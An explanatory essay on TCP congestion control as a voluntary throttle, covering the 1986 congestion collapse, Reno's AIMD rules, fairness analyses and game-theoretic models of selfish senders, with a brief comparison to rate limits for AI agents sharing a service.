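# TCP congestion control as a voluntary throttle: what the Internet shows about limits that depend on the sender's compliance

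## How Internet senders slow themselves down

Congestion control is the part of Internet software that decides how fast a computer sends data when many computers share the same links. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries a large part of the world's web pages and downloads, has had it since the late 1980s. When someone downloads a file, the speed depends mainly on software at the sending end, which raises or lowers its rate according to reports from the receiving computer. The network between the two computers does little more than forward packets, the small chunks in which data travels. A router, which passes packets from one link to the next, queues arriving packets, sends them on in order, and drops any that arrive while the queue is full.

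Most Internet providers use simple first-in, first-out (FIFO) queues, according to *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services* by Philip, Seshan and colleagues. In a FIFO queue, a sender's share of a crowded link depends on how much it sends. If one user transmits two packets a second and another transmits one, the first gets twice the throughput, and nothing in the network corrects the imbalance. Some operators configure routers to serve users in turn (fair queueing), but FIFO is the default. The slowing down that keeps shared links usable is therefore mostly a voluntary throttle, which works only if senders apply it to themselves.

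### The collapse of 1986

TCP originally lacked this throttle. It limited unacknowledged data to protect the receiver's memory, but did not account for congestion on the links. In October 1986 the Internet had the first of a series of breakdowns. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reported that throughput between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards and three network hops apart, fell from 32 kilobits per second to 40 bits per second. At that speed, a page of 2,000 characters takes nearly seven minutes to arrive instead of half a second. A revised version from November 1988, under the same title (Jacobson and Karels, 1988), reported that routers across the Internet now commonly dropped 10% of incoming packets because their queues overflowed.

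Heavy demand alone would have slowed everyone down without wiping out nearly all useful traffic. The rest of the damage came from retransmission. A TCP receiver sends acknowledgements (ACKs) to report which data has arrived. If the sender gets no ACK for a packet before a timer runs out, it sends the packet again. Nagle (1984), in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, had already described how this goes wrong. The round-trip time (RTT), the time from sending a packet to receiving its ACK, grows as queues lengthen. If the RTT rises faster than the sender's estimate of it, the timer runs out while the packet is still in a queue. The sender then adds a second copy, and later perhaps a third, to a network that is already overloaded. The copies lengthen the queues and more timers run out, until duplicates take up most of the links' capacity. Nagle called this congestion collapse. *Congestion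 Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000) gives the usual informal definition, which is that more load on the network results in less useful work.

The collapsed state is also stable. Nagle's team at Ford Aerospace deliberately pushed its private network, which ran on the same protocols, into collapse, and it stayed collapsed. Adding memory to the routers does not help, because longer queues only delay the first drops. By then the round-trip time is even longer, and a larger fraction of the packets are duplicates.

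Jacobson noted that in queueing theory the RTT and its variation both grow like 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the load as a fraction of capacity. At 75% load, the RTT should vary by a factor of sixteen. The timer rule suggested in the TCP specification, which waited twice the average RTT before retransmitting, could cope with loads of 30% at most. In a trace of one transfer, the sender used only 35% of the available bandwidth and wasted the rest on retransmissions, sending some of the data five times.

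Routers could already send a "source quench" message to ask a computer that was overloading them to slow down, but Nagle recorded a case from late 1983 in which this failed. A software bug made one computer on the ARPANET, the research network from which the Internet grew, retransmit the same packet as fast as the network would take it. The router between the ARPANET and Ford's network kept sending quench messages, but the faulty machine ignored them for several hours, until it crashed. Ford's network was effectively cut off from the ARPANET the whole time, although nobody involved was trying to gain anything.

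### One connection, step by step

Jacobson and his collaborator Mike Karels repaired TCP by changing only the software on the end computers, in the widely used Berkeley version of Unix. They started from a principle they called conservation of packets: once a connection is running steadily, a new packet should enter the network only when an old one has left. The sender can follow this rule because each ACK shows that a packet has arrived. ACKs also return at the pace of the bottleneck, the link whose capacity limits the connection, because packets leave that link no faster than it can carry them. A sender that releases one packet per ACK therefore matches the bottleneck's speed without measuring it.

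The sender sets its own limit, called the congestion window, on how much unacknowledged data it can have in the network at once. Its speed is roughly the window divided by the RTT. With packets of 1,500 bytes and an RTT of 50 milliseconds, a window of 12 packets gives about 2.9 megabits per second, and a window of 6 gives half that. The receiver also sets a limit, and the sender keeps to the smaller of the two.

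Allman, Paxson and Blanton (2009), in *TCP Congestion Control*, set out the standard procedure, whose classic form engineers call Reno:

1. **Slow start.** The sender begins with a small window (one packet in Jacobson's version, an upper limit of two to four in the 2009 standard) and adds one packet for every ACK. A full window of packets brings back a full window of ACKs, so the window doubles every round trip. The start is slow only by comparison with sending everything at once.
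2. **Additive increase.** Above a certain threshold the sender becomes more careful and adds about one packet per round trip.
3. **Multiplicative decrease.** A receiver acknowledges the last packet of an unbroken series. If packet 7 goes missing and packets 8, 9 and 10 arrive, it acknowledges packet 6 three more times. The sender takes three such duplicates as a sign of loss, resends the missing packet, halves its window and carries on from there.
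4. **Timeout.** If the timer runs out with no useful ACK, the sender sets the threshold to half the data then in flight, cuts the window to one packet and goes back to slow start.

The second and third steps together make up the rule known as AIMD, for additive increase, multiplicative decrease.

Suppose that a path can hold 12 packets, counting those in transit and those in the bottleneck's queue. A sender has just timed out with a window of 16, so its threshold is 8 and its window is 1. Slightly simplified, the next twelve round trips go like this:

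| Round trip | Window (packets) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Slow start begins |
| 2 | 2 | Window doubles |
| 3 | 4 | Window doubles |
| 4 | 8 | Window reaches the threshold |
| 5 | 9 | Additive increase begins |
| 6 | 10 | One packet more |
| 7 | 11 | One packet more |
| 8 | 12 | The path is full |
| 9 | 13 | The router drops one packet |
| 10 | 6 | Three duplicate ACKs arrive; the sender halves its window |
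| 11 | 7 | Additive increase resumes |
| 12 | 8 | One packet more |

If nothing else changes, the window climbs back to 13, loses a packet and halves again, roughly every eight round trips. If the ACKs had stopped altogether in round 9, the sender would have gone back to 1 and then climbed through 2 and 4 to its new threshold of 6. Many real transfers end before the halving rule ever applies. Duke and Fairhurst point out in *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* that many short flows (a flow is one stream of packets between two programs, such as a single TCP connection) finish while still in slow start, without ever losing a packet.

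Loss is a crude signal, but every network in 1988 already produced it, so no router needed changing. Jacobson estimated that on most paths fewer than 1% of packets were lost to damage in transit, so a missing packet probably meant a full queue. The inference is weaker on wireless links, where, as Philip and colleagues note, radio interference can also destroy packets. Relying on loss also adds delay for everybody sharing a queue, even when every sender complies, because a Reno sender keeps speeding up until the queue overflows. According to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*, Brakmo and Peterson realised that growing delay could serve as an earlier warning, and they based their 1994 algorithm, Vegas, on that idea.

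The constants in the rule rest on loose arguments. Jacobson described his argument for halving as "handwaving". During slow start, half the current window is the largest amount that has recently got through without loss. In steady running, a loss probably means that one new flow has joined one existing flow, which leaves each with half the link. He argued for small, constant increases because a network saturates easily and recovers slowly, which makes overshooting harmful, and any exponential growth soon overshoots. He thought that even an increase of one packet per round trip was almost certainly too much. AIMD also tends to bring competing flows towards equal shares, but Jacobson did not use that to justify these numbers.

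The rule worked in Jacobson's tests. He sent four one-megabyte transfers at once across a link that could carry 25 kilobytes per second, with windows large enough for any two of them to overflow the queue. Without congestion avoidance, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were retransmissions. One transfer got 8 kilobytes per second, two got 5, one got 0.5, and about 6 kilobytes per second of the link's capacity was wasted. With congestion avoidance, only 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions, and the four transfers used the whole link. Two got 8 kilobytes per second, but the other two got 4.5 because they were sending to computers with older software that acknowledged packets in batches, which made the senders transmit in bursts and lose more packets.

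Jacobson ran these tests on his own design, in conditions he chose to provoke congestion, and all four senders in the second run followed the new rule. The tests are good evidence that a group of compliant senders can avoid collapse, but they didn't include a sender that did not slow down while the others did. Jacobson did not expect the end computers to solve that problem. He wrote that only routers, where flows meet, have enough information to control how flows share capacity.

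Another trace helps explain why people adopted the new software. On a path with 20 kilobytes per second available, a single sender got 7 without slow start and 16 with it, and the 16 would have approached 20 in a longer transfer. The old behaviour hurt the sender as well as its neighbours, so adopting at least this part of the throttle was in the sender's own interest.

### Where the throttle relies on compliance

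The scheme assumes that the sender obeys the rule. Under the 2009 standard, a TCP sender "MUST NOT be more aggressive" than the algorithms allow. But the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standard, cannot control which networking software people install. CUBIC, a successor to Reno, became the default in Linux and was running on a significant fraction of Internet connections years before the IETF published a description of it. BBR, which Google released in 2016, also spread widely without IETF approval. Duke and Fairhurst conclude in the IETF's own guidance that publication does not control deployment.

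After a loss, CUBIC cuts its window to 0.7 of its former size, where Reno cuts to 0.5, and it can grow faster between losses. *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks*, by Xu, Ha and colleagues, lists it as the default in the Linux, Windows and Apple stacks and amends the 2009 rule to permit its behaviour. CUBIC's designers wanted to use fast, long-distance links that Reno left partly idle, and they built it to behave like Reno on shorter, slower paths, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. Still, the specification changed the rule to fit what the software was already doing. In 2000, Floyd worried about a less innocent version, in which vendors send faster than the shared rule allows to gain at others' expense. One vendor would sell a "faster TCP", rivals would respond, and the spiral would end with no effective congestion avoidance.

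The scheme also assumes that the receiver reports honestly, because the sender learns about the path from the receiver's ACKs. A receiver can get a faster download by acknowledging one packet in several pieces. A sender that enlarges its window by a full packet for every ACK will then speed up far too quickly. Allman and colleagues recommend counting acknowledged bytes instead, which removes the gain from this trick. They also mention that a receiver can invent duplicate ACKs to inflate the window during recovery from a loss, so that a sender following its own rule still sends too fast.

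Finally, the scheme assumes that each user opens a reasonable number of flows. The rule limits each flow, regardless of who owns it. If two people share a link with one flow each, and flows get equal shares, each person gets half. If one of them opens nine flows, that person gets 90% of the link, even though all ten flows obey the rule. Floyd noted that some web browsers had already opened several connections to the same site. Under the web standard of the time, browsers were supposed to open no more than two per server, but this limit was also voluntary. In 2024, Philip and colleagues found that Mega, a file-sharing service, still used several parallel connections to fetch a single file. They say this is part of the reason Mega leaves so little bandwidth to its competitors.

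People who design limits for AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks largely on its own) have a similar problem, because many agents may use one service without coordination. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which eleven coding agents shared one account and three failed with connection errors, although the service could have handled all eleven in turn. Its solution is a program between the agents and the service that paces requests with a version of AIMD. *BeLLMan* (2025) describes something closer to a voluntary throttle. When the service is overloaded, it adds an instruction to the prompt telling the model to answer in fewer words, so any relief depends on the model's compliance.

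Evidence on how well such limits hold up comes from mathematical models, controlled experiments and field observations. Models predict what would happen if every sender put its own throughput first, but the predictions depend on assumptions about queues and the senders' choices. Experiments with altered TCP software, or with AI agents that share a limited resource, can establish that a certain kind of defection benefits the sender or that agents exhaust what they share, but not how common either is outside the laboratory. Measuring that requires field observations, such as surveys of the algorithms that web servers run or logs of whether automated crawlers slow down when site owners ask them to. These observations can show that an operator complied, but they seldom show why.

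## Why additive increase and multiplicative decrease lead to equal shares

The standard explanation of why AIMD pulls competing flows towards equal shares comes from Chiu and Jain's *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (1989). They were working on a scheme in which routers set a single bit in passing packets to signal overload. A flow therefore learns only whether the total load is above or below a target, not how many other flows there are or how fast they send. Chiu and Jain wanted to know which rules for speeding up and slowing down would still bring the total near the target and the individual rates near each other.

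### Two flows on one link

Suppose two flows share a link with a capacity of 100, and one sends at 70 and the other at 10. Each adds 10 per step. Once the total exceeds 100, each halves its rate.

| Step | Flow A | Flow B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 10 | 80 | 60 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 120 | 60 |
| 3 (both halve) | 45 | 15 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 55 | 25 | 80 | 30 |
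| 5 | 65 | 35 | 100 | 30 |
| 6 | 75 | 45 | 120 | 30 |
| 7 (both halve) | 37.5 | 22.5 | 60 | 15 |

Adding 10 to both rates leaves the gap between them unchanged, and halving both rates halves it. Successive cuts therefore shrink the gap from 60 to 30, then 15, then 7.5. Eventually the two flows rise and fall together between about 30 and 60. They never settle at 50, because the signal always causes them to either raise or lower their rates.

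Other simple rules don't lead to equal shares. If each flow subtracted 20 instead of halving, the pair would drop from 90 and 30 back to 70 and 10, and the gap would stay at 60 through every cycle. If each flow grew by 50% per step and then halved, the rates would go from 70 and 10 to 105 and 15, then to 52.5 and 7.5. Flow A would always have seven times as much as flow B. Growing by a percentage and subtracting a fixed amount makes the shares even less equal. If each flow subtracted 10 after reaching 105 and 15, the rates would be 95 and 5.

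Chiu and Jain plotted the rates of two flows as a moving point, with one flow's rate on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. Equal shares lie on the diagonal. When both flows add the same amount, the point moves parallel to the diagonal, and when both multiply their rates by the same factor, it moves along a straight line through the origin. Under AIMD, each increase keeps the point at the same distance from the diagonal and each decrease brings it closer, so the shares become more equal with every round.

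For more than two flows, they measured fairness with the index (Σx)² / (n Σx²), where x is each flow's rate and n is the number of flows. The index is 1 when all rates are equal and 1/n when one flow has all the bandwidth. In the example, it starts at 0.64 and is 0.80 after the first cut, 0.94 after the second and 0.98 after the third. Multiplying every rate by the same factor does not change the index, so it rises only while the flows are adding to their rates.

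They then considered every linear rule, meaning one that multiplies a flow's rate by one constant and adds another. A flow that sees only the one-bit signal has to slow down whenever the network is overloaded, whatever its rate. That rules out cutting the rate by a percentage and then adding a constant, since a slow enough flow would gain more from the constant than it lost in the cut. Subtracting a fixed amount is also ruled out, because it takes proportionally more from the slower flow. So the decrease has to be purely multiplicative. The increase needs an additive part and may also have a multiplicative one, but pure addition reaches equal shares fastest. Step size is a compromise, because larger steps reach the target sooner but overshoot it further.

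### When losses and round trips differ

The proof applies to flows that share one bottleneck, use the same constants, get the same signal at the same moment, and react before the next signal comes. Chiu and Jain supported the results with detailed simulations, but warned that convergence was not guaranteed if feedback reached some flows much later, or much less often, than others.

On the Internet, an overflowing queue may drop packets from only one flow. If flows A and B are at 90 and 30 and only A loses a packet, they go to 45 and 30, which is closer than a shared cut would bring them. If only B loses a packet, they go to 90 and 15. A is more likely to lose a packet, because a full queue gives all flows about the same loss rate, as Briscoe (2007) points out in *Flow Rate Fairness*, and A sends three times as many packets. On average, the flows therefore still move towards equal shares,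 though a single cut can widen the gap. This tendency is weaker when some flows are more exposed to loss than others, as the bursty transfers in Jacobson's test were.

Differences in round-trip time (RTT) cause more lasting inequality. A TCP flow adds one packet to its window per round trip, so a flow with an RTT of 50 milliseconds adds 20 packets every second, while one with an RTT of 100 milliseconds adds 10. With the same window size, the 50-millisecond flow also sends twice as fast. If both flows always lose packets at the same moments, the two effects multiply and the 50-millisecond flow gets four times the rate of the other. If the flows have equal loss rates, it gets twice the rate. Both senders follow the rule exactly, but one gets a larger share because its server is closer.

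Briscoe traces this bias to the original decision to add no more than one packet per round trip. He notes that an algorithm can react slowly on long paths and still converge on the same rate as on short ones, as FAST TCP does. Floyd and Allman (2008), in *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic*, agree that removing the bias from TCP would be straightforward. They think the obstacle is that engineers have never settled how speed should depend on RTT.

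Convergence also takes time, which short flows may not have. The example above needed seven steps to bring the gap from 60 to 15.

### What a flow gains by changing its constants

Chiu and Jain gave all flows the same constants. Suppose instead that a flow adds *a* packets to its window per round trip and cuts the window by a fraction *b* after a loss. Reno has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1/2. Floyd, Handley and Padhye (2000), in *A Comparison of Equation-Based and AIMD Congestion Control*, calculated the speed of such a flow in a simple model, where the network drops one packet each time the window reaches *W* packets. The derivation needs only the geometry of the sawtooth that results:

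1. After a loss the window is (1 − *b*)*W*. It has *bW* packets to regain at *a* per round trip, so a cycle lasts *bW*/*a* round trips.
2. The average window lies halfway between the lowest and highest values, at (2 − *b*)*W*/2.
3. The flow sends one average window per round trip, which makes *b*(2 − *b*)*W*²/(2*a*) packets per cycle.
4. The network drops one of them, so the loss rate is *p* = 2*a*/(*b*(2 − *b*)*W*²). Solving for *W* gives *W* = sqrt(2*a*/(*b*(2 − *b*)*p*)).
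5. The speed is the average window divided by the RTT.

Putting the last two steps together gives

rate = sqrt(*a*(2 − *b*)/(2*b*)) / (RTT × sqrt(*p*))

in packets per second. For Reno the first square root is sqrt(1.5), or about 1.22. Mathis, Semke and colleagues, in *The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm*, derived the same constant from the area under Reno's sawtooth. With packets of 1,500 bytes, an RTT of 50 milliseconds and a loss rate of 1%, a Reno flow gets about 245 packets per second, or 2.9 megabits. To go ten times as fast it needs a loss rate a hundred times lower.

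The formula also gives the gain from defecting. Speed is proportional to the square root of *a*, so a flow that quadruples *a* doubles its speed at the same loss rate. A flow can also double its speed in other ways.

| Behaviour | Constant | Speed compared with one Reno flow |
|---|---|---|
| Reno (*a* = 1, *b* = 1/2) | 1.22 | 1 |
| Faster increase (*a* = 4, *b* = 1/2) | 2.45 | 2 |
| Smaller cut (*a* = 1, *b* = 2/13, about 15%) | 2.45 | 2 |
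| Two Reno flows at once | 2.45 together | 2 |
| Smaller cut and slower increase (*a* = 1/5, *b* = 1/8) | 1.22 | 1 |

Link capacity is fixed, so a flow that speeds up takes bandwidth from the others. Suppose ten flows with equal RTTs share a bottleneck and one of them sets *a* to 4. It now runs twice as fast as each of the others, so its share of the link rises from 10% to 18% and theirs fall to 9% each. The others slow down because the loss rate rises by about a fifth. If all ten flows make the same change, each gets 10% again, but the loss rate is four times what it was originally. These figures assume that the flows have equal loss rates. If each flow instead loses exactly one packet at every overflow, which is closer to Chiu and Jain's model, a flow with *a* = 4 gets four times as much bandwidth as each of the others.

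The bottom row of the table shows why different constants don't prove that a sender is cheating. A flow that cuts its window by a smaller fraction, *b*, can compensate by adding fewer packets, *a*, per round trip. Floyd and colleagues found that the two effects cancel when *a* = 3*b*/(2 − *b*). They wanted smaller cuts for applications such as streaming, which suffer when the speed suddenly halves. A flow that cuts by 30%, as CUBIC does, would have to add about 0.53 packets per round trip.

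According to the model, flows with *a* = 1/5 and *b* = 1/8 should get the same bandwidth as ordinary TCP, but in simulations with loss rates of 2% to 3% they got only 70% as much. Doubling *a* to 2/5 brought them closer to TCP's share. Floyd and colleagues had no good explanation for the gap, though they suspected it arose because the model assumes evenly spaced losses and ignores timeouts. The multiples in the table therefore only roughly indicate how much a real sender would gain.

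Mathis and colleagues examined the limits of the Reno version of the formula in more detail. Many receivers acknowledge only every other packet, which makes the sender's window grow half as fast and lowers the constant to 0.87. In their simulations the formula fitted well at loss rates below 1%, but by 10% timeouts had a large effect. It does not describe short connections, or flows held back by the receiver's own limit or a lack of data. Mathis and colleagues recommend treating it in many cases as an upper bound.

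### Three meanings of a fair share

On a single link where every flow could use more capacity than it gets, the obvious fair share seems to be the link's capacity divided by the number of flows. The fair share is less obvious when some flows need less than that or cross several crowded links.

Max-min fairness handles both cases by protecting the smallest rates. *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness* (Le Boudec, 2021) defines an allocation as max-min fair if no flow's rate can increase without reducing that of a flow with an equal or lower rate. To find this allocation, raise all rates together from zero and freeze each flow when its demand is met or a link on its path fills up. On a link with a capacity of 100, four flows with demands of 10, 30, 80 and 80 get 10, 30, 30 and 30. The two smaller demands are met in full, and the two larger flows split the remaining 60 equally.

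An allocation is proportionally fair if, for every possible alternative, the flows' percentage gains and losses would add up to zero or less. Le Boudec shows how this differs from max-min fairness with a network of four links in a row, where one long flow crosses all the links and each link also carries one short flow of its own. With a capacity of 10 per link, max-min fairness gives every flow 5. If the long flow gives up 1, it loses 20%, but each of the four short flows gains 20%. The percentages add up to plus 60, so the max-min allocation gives the long flow too much to be proportionally fair.

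| Allocation | Long flow | Each short flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Proportionally fair | 2 | 8 | 34 |
| Reno, assuming equal RTTs | 3.3 | 6.7 | 30 |
| Max-min fair | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The Reno row follows from the throughput formula. The long flow loses packets on four links, so its loss rate is about four times that of a short flow, and its speed is half the short flow's. In practice its RTT would probably be longer too, which would reduce its share further.

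In *Rate control in communication networks*, Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) connected AIMD with these definitions by generalising it to large networks and proving that their versions are stable around a proportionally fair optimum. Reno does not reach that optimum because its speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss rate, whereas proportional fairness requires speed to be inversely proportional to the loss rate itself.

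*Structural Properties of Proportional Fairness* (2007) describes a single scale, developed by Jeonghoon Mo and Jean Walrand, that covers these definitions of fairness. The network maximises the sum of *x*^(1−α)/(1−α) over all flows, where *x* is a flow's rate and α sets how much weight small rates get. Setting α to 0 maximises the total rate. At α = 1 the expression becomes a logarithm, which gives proportional fairness, and as α grows without limit the result approaches max-min fairness. The Reno row corresponds to α = 2.

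TCP-friendliness is a more modest standard, which a flow meets if it sends no faster than a standard TCP flow would with the same loss rate, RTT and packet size. Engineers can check this with the throughput formula, and some algorithms use a version of it to set their sending rate. But the standard measures fairness against TCP's own behaviour, so a flow with a short RTT can take several times its neighbour's share and still be TCP-friendly. One person can also open nine flows, each of them TCP-friendly.

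Briscoe observes that a flow that reacts more slowly than TCP may cause more congestion even at the same average speed, because it takes more capacity than TCP when the link is crowded and less when there is room. The IETF's 2025 guidance, by Duke and Fairhurst, no longer requires new algorithms to be strictly friendly to Reno or CUBIC. Under the guidance, evaluators should consider how much a new algorithm would harm other flows compared with existing standards, including through added delay and packet loss as well as lost speed.

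### Briscoe's objection

Briscoe, an engineer at BT and University College London, thought that this work on flow rates addressed the wrong question. He argued that fairness is owed to people and organisations, while a flow is only a transfer between two programs. He compared equal flow rates to handing out food rations in boxes of equal size without checking how many boxes each person takes or how often.

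Anyone can therefore get more of a link's capacity by opening more flows or keeping them running longer, without changing *a* or *b*. According to Briscoe, file-sharing programs were doing both by 2007. A router that policed each flow, or each pair of addresses, would not help much. Suppose three pairs of computers relay parts of each other's transfers, so that each of the three senders has a flow to each of the three receivers, making nine flows across the bottleneck. A fourth pair that opens just one flow gets a tenth of the link, while each of the other pairs gets three tenths.

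He proposed measuring how much congestion each user's traffic causes for everyone else. His measure, congestion volume, is a user's sending rate multiplied by the fraction of traffic the link cannot carry, added up over time. If two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a link that carries 450, a tenth of the traffic is excess. Over half a second, the first user causes 10 kilobits of congestion and the second causes 15. Splitting a transfer into nine flows does not change its congestion volume. A provider could then limit the congestion volume each customer causes in a month under an ordinary flat-rate contract, and customers could divide their allowance among their flows as they liked.

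The theory behind this comes from a 1997 paper by Kelly, summarised in ICIR's *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion*, a reading list from a research centre in Berkeley. Kelly assumed that each increase in speed is worth a little less to a user than the one before. Under that assumption, the total benefit to users is greatest when the network shares capacity in proportion to what each user chooses to pay.

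Floyd and Allman wrote their paper in response to Briscoe's, but said it was not a rebuttal. They defended rough equality between flows because it needs no special equipment in routers and no new contracts between providers, and because it had kept the Internet usable for twenty years while giving everybody some share. They doubted that the Internet community had agreed on "you get what you pay for" as a goal, since people with more money could then crowd out people with less. Briscoe's scheme would also need routers that mark packets, devices to enforce the limits, and new agreements between providers, all of which might be hard to introduce. On long transfers, they saw nothing wrong with someone who is online for ten hours getting the same speed as someone who is online for ten minutes.

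The objection had also come up on a mailing list for network researchers in January 2007. Sergey Gorinsky, quoted by Wroclawski in *why fair sharing?* (2007), said that one application can appear as many flows, so fairness should apply to the people behind the flows, but that this would require a very different network. In the same discussion, Antonov (2007) welcomed most of Briscoe's argument but rejected its economics. He wrote that Internet providers maximise profit, so a scheme based only on costs rests on a mistaken view of what they want.

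None of these replies shows that equal shares for flows mean equal shares for users. Floyd and Allman list the number of connections a user may open among the unsettled questions, and they accept that nothing guarantees users will not game the system. They argue that the arrangement has worked well enough and that partial enforcement may be enough. Briscoe is more convincing about what the theory proves, but his remedy assumes that providers would install mechanisms to count and limit congestion, which is harder to establish.

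Both sides start from the fact that senders mostly cooperate, which the mathematics cannot explain. Chiu and Jain assume in their model that users "cooperate with the system". Their proof shows that flows converge if they all follow the rule, but it doesn't explain why any of them would follow it. If the two flows in the earlier example are now equal at 50 each, and flow B stops halving its rate while flow A continues to obey, then after three overflows A is at 15 and B is at 80. Whether B's owner would do this, and how A's owner would respond, are questions for game theory.

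## What selfish senders do in game-theoretic models

Nagle (1985), in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*, treated congestion as a game before Jacobson and Karels repaired TCP. He observed that with a FIFO queue, whoever sends the most packets gets the largest share of the link. Each computer can therefore normally get more by sending more, but if they all do so, total throughput falls.

Suppose two senders, A and B, share a 100-megabit link, and each can follow the shared rule or defect. The figures below are invented, but they match the pattern Nagle described. Each cell gives A's throughput, then B's, in megabits per second.

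| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 50, 50 | 10, 80 |
| A defects | 80, 10 | 30, 30 |

If A complies, B gets 80 by defecting and 50 by complying. If A defects, B gets 30 by defecting and 10 by complying. B does better by defecting either way, and so does A, so they end up with 30 each when they could have had 50. The bottom-right cell is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. In lecture notes for a networking course at Purdue University, Park points out that such equilibria are in general neither efficient nor fair.

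Game theorists call this two-player game the prisoner's dilemma. Nagle thought the tragedy of the commons was a closer match, because many users share a free resource and each gains by taking more of it until it collapses. He expected cooperation to work among a few players and to break down as their number grew. Requiring good behaviour would also be difficult, because it is hard to define a computer's good behaviour by the traffic others can observe it sending. He preferred to change the rules so that senders would benefit from restraint, and proposed that routers serve senders in turn.

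The player in this game is a computer running a fixed program. Nagle wrote that this does not ensure restraint, because the programmer may have tuned the program to benefit that one computer. He compared such software to telephones that automatically redial failed calls, which put so much load on exchanges that Brazil banned them. He expected competing vendors to tune TCP the same way, and already saw signs of this in the software of one popular workstation manufacturer.

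### When everyone sends flat out

The dilemma depends on the bottom-right cell, where both senders defect. If they still got 50 each, neither would have lost anything. In *A mathematical model for the TCP Tragedy of the Commons*, López, del Rey Almansa and colleagues (2005) therefore set two conditions for a tragedy. There must always be an incentive for one more host to defect, and hosts must get less when all defect than when all comply.

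In their simplest model, a number of hosts send packets through one router, and the link carries one packet per time slot. Complying hosts take turns. Defectors ignore the turns and, in the most aggressive case, send in every slot. When several packets arrive together, the router accepts one at random and drops the others. For ten hosts, the formulas give these shares of the link:

| Defectors | Each defector | Each complying host |
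|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 55% | 5% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 1.7% |
| 9 | 11% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | – |

The first condition holds in every row. Even the last complying host, with 1% of the link, would get 10% by defecting. But the second condition fails, because ten defectors get what ten complying hosts got. The link is busy in every slot either way, and this version of the model assumes that every packet it carries is useful.

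López and colleagues drop that assumption in a fuller version, in which hosts may resend packets that have already arrived. These duplicates use up slots without delivering anything new, as they did in the 1986 collapse.

Senders can also waste capacity when their packets cross more than one crowded link. Suppose A and B share a link of 10 megabits per second, and A's packets then continue over a link of 1 megabit per second. With congestion control, A slows to 1 and B can use the other 9, so the network delivers 10 in total. If both send at 10, the first link carries 5 from each, but the second link can take only 1 of A's 5. The network then delivers only 6, because the other 4 megabits per second on the first link carry packets that a router later drops. This kind of waste occurs only if some flow crosses more than one crowded link.

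Nagle worked out an extreme case of the same problem. Packets at the time carried a lifetime, 15 seconds by default, after which routers discarded them. He imagined a router with unlimited memory, which never drops a packet for lack of space. Under constant overload, its queue grows until packets wait for almost their entire lifetime. The router discards those that have expired and forwards the rest with one second left. The next router subtracts at least one second and discards them all. A network with two such routers therefore delivers nothing, even though its first link is always busy.

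Nagle calculated that a router with four links of 56 kilobits per second would need 420 kilobytes of memory to hold packets until they expired, a modest amount even in 1985. When he tried to produce the effect on his company's network, the TCP connection gave up after 916 packets had piled up in the queue, so the network never reached the zero throughput he had predicted. López and colleagues called his assumptions very restrictive and his results highly pessimistic. Routers now use the lifetime field to count hops instead of seconds, so packets no longer expire while waiting in a queue.

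When no sender slows down, a network can lose none or all of its useful throughput, depending on how many packets arrive twice or are dropped before reaching their destination.

### The TCP Game

A subtler defector keeps TCP's rule but changes its constants. *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) analyses this as a "TCP Game", in which each player is a flow that chooses its own *a* (packets added per round trip) and *b* (fraction cut after a loss). A flow's payoff is its goodput, the data it transfers in a given time minus whatever it had to resend. The paper uses mathematical analysis and simulation to find the game's Nash equilibria and how efficiently the network runs at each one.

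The equilibria were reasonably efficient with Reno's loss recovery and ordinary FIFO queues, but very inefficient with selective acknowledgements (SACK), a newer recovery method. Switching to routers that start dropping packets at random before the queue fills did not help. Akella and colleagues concluded that the earlier Internet could have survived greedy users but that the Internet of 2002 was vulnerable to them.

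Reno discouraged greed because it recovered poorly from multiple losses. A Reno sender can repair a single missing packet quickly, but often has to wait for a timeout if several from the same window are missing. A flow that adds one packet to its window per round trip overshoots a full queue by very little, while a flow that adds eight may lose several packets at once. If the timer takes one second and the RTT is 50 milliseconds, a greedy flow that times out is silent for twenty round trips, during which each neighbouring flow can add up to twenty packets to its own window.

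With SACK, the receiver reports which packets have arrived, including those after a gap, so the sender can fill many gaps without a timeout and cut its window only once. This clearly helps honest senders, who also lose several packets at a time when queues overflow. But it removes the penalty for aggressive senders, which was a side effect of a weakness in Reno.

Christin, Grossklags and Chuang (2004), in *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems*, give the formula behind the SACK result. If every flow makes the same cut after a loss, flow *i* gets

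goodput = *c* × *a*ᵢ / (sum of *a* over all flows)

where *c* is the link's capacity. If one of ten flows sets *a* to 4 and the others keep it at 1, that flow gets 4/13 of the link, or 31%. Raising *a* always raises a flow's share, so the best choice is to raise it without limit. If *a* is fixed instead, the best choice is not to cut the window at all. At the equilibrium, every sender has in effect switched congestion control off.

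Christin and colleagues knew of no collapse caused by misbehaving senders, even though SACK and a related version, NewReno, together carried the overwhelming majority of Internet traffic by 2004, and the game predicts much the same outcome for both. Akella and colleagues had suggested that users find it technically difficult to alter their TCP software. Christin and colleagues modelled this by assuming that a sender changes its behaviour only if it gains more than some minimum amount. When *n* flows share a link of capacity *c* and all start with *a* = 1, a flow that raises *a* by *K* gains less than *cK*/*n*. On a 100-megabit link with 1,000 flows, a flow that raises *a* from 1 to 4 gains less than 0.3 megabits per second, which may not be worth the trouble.

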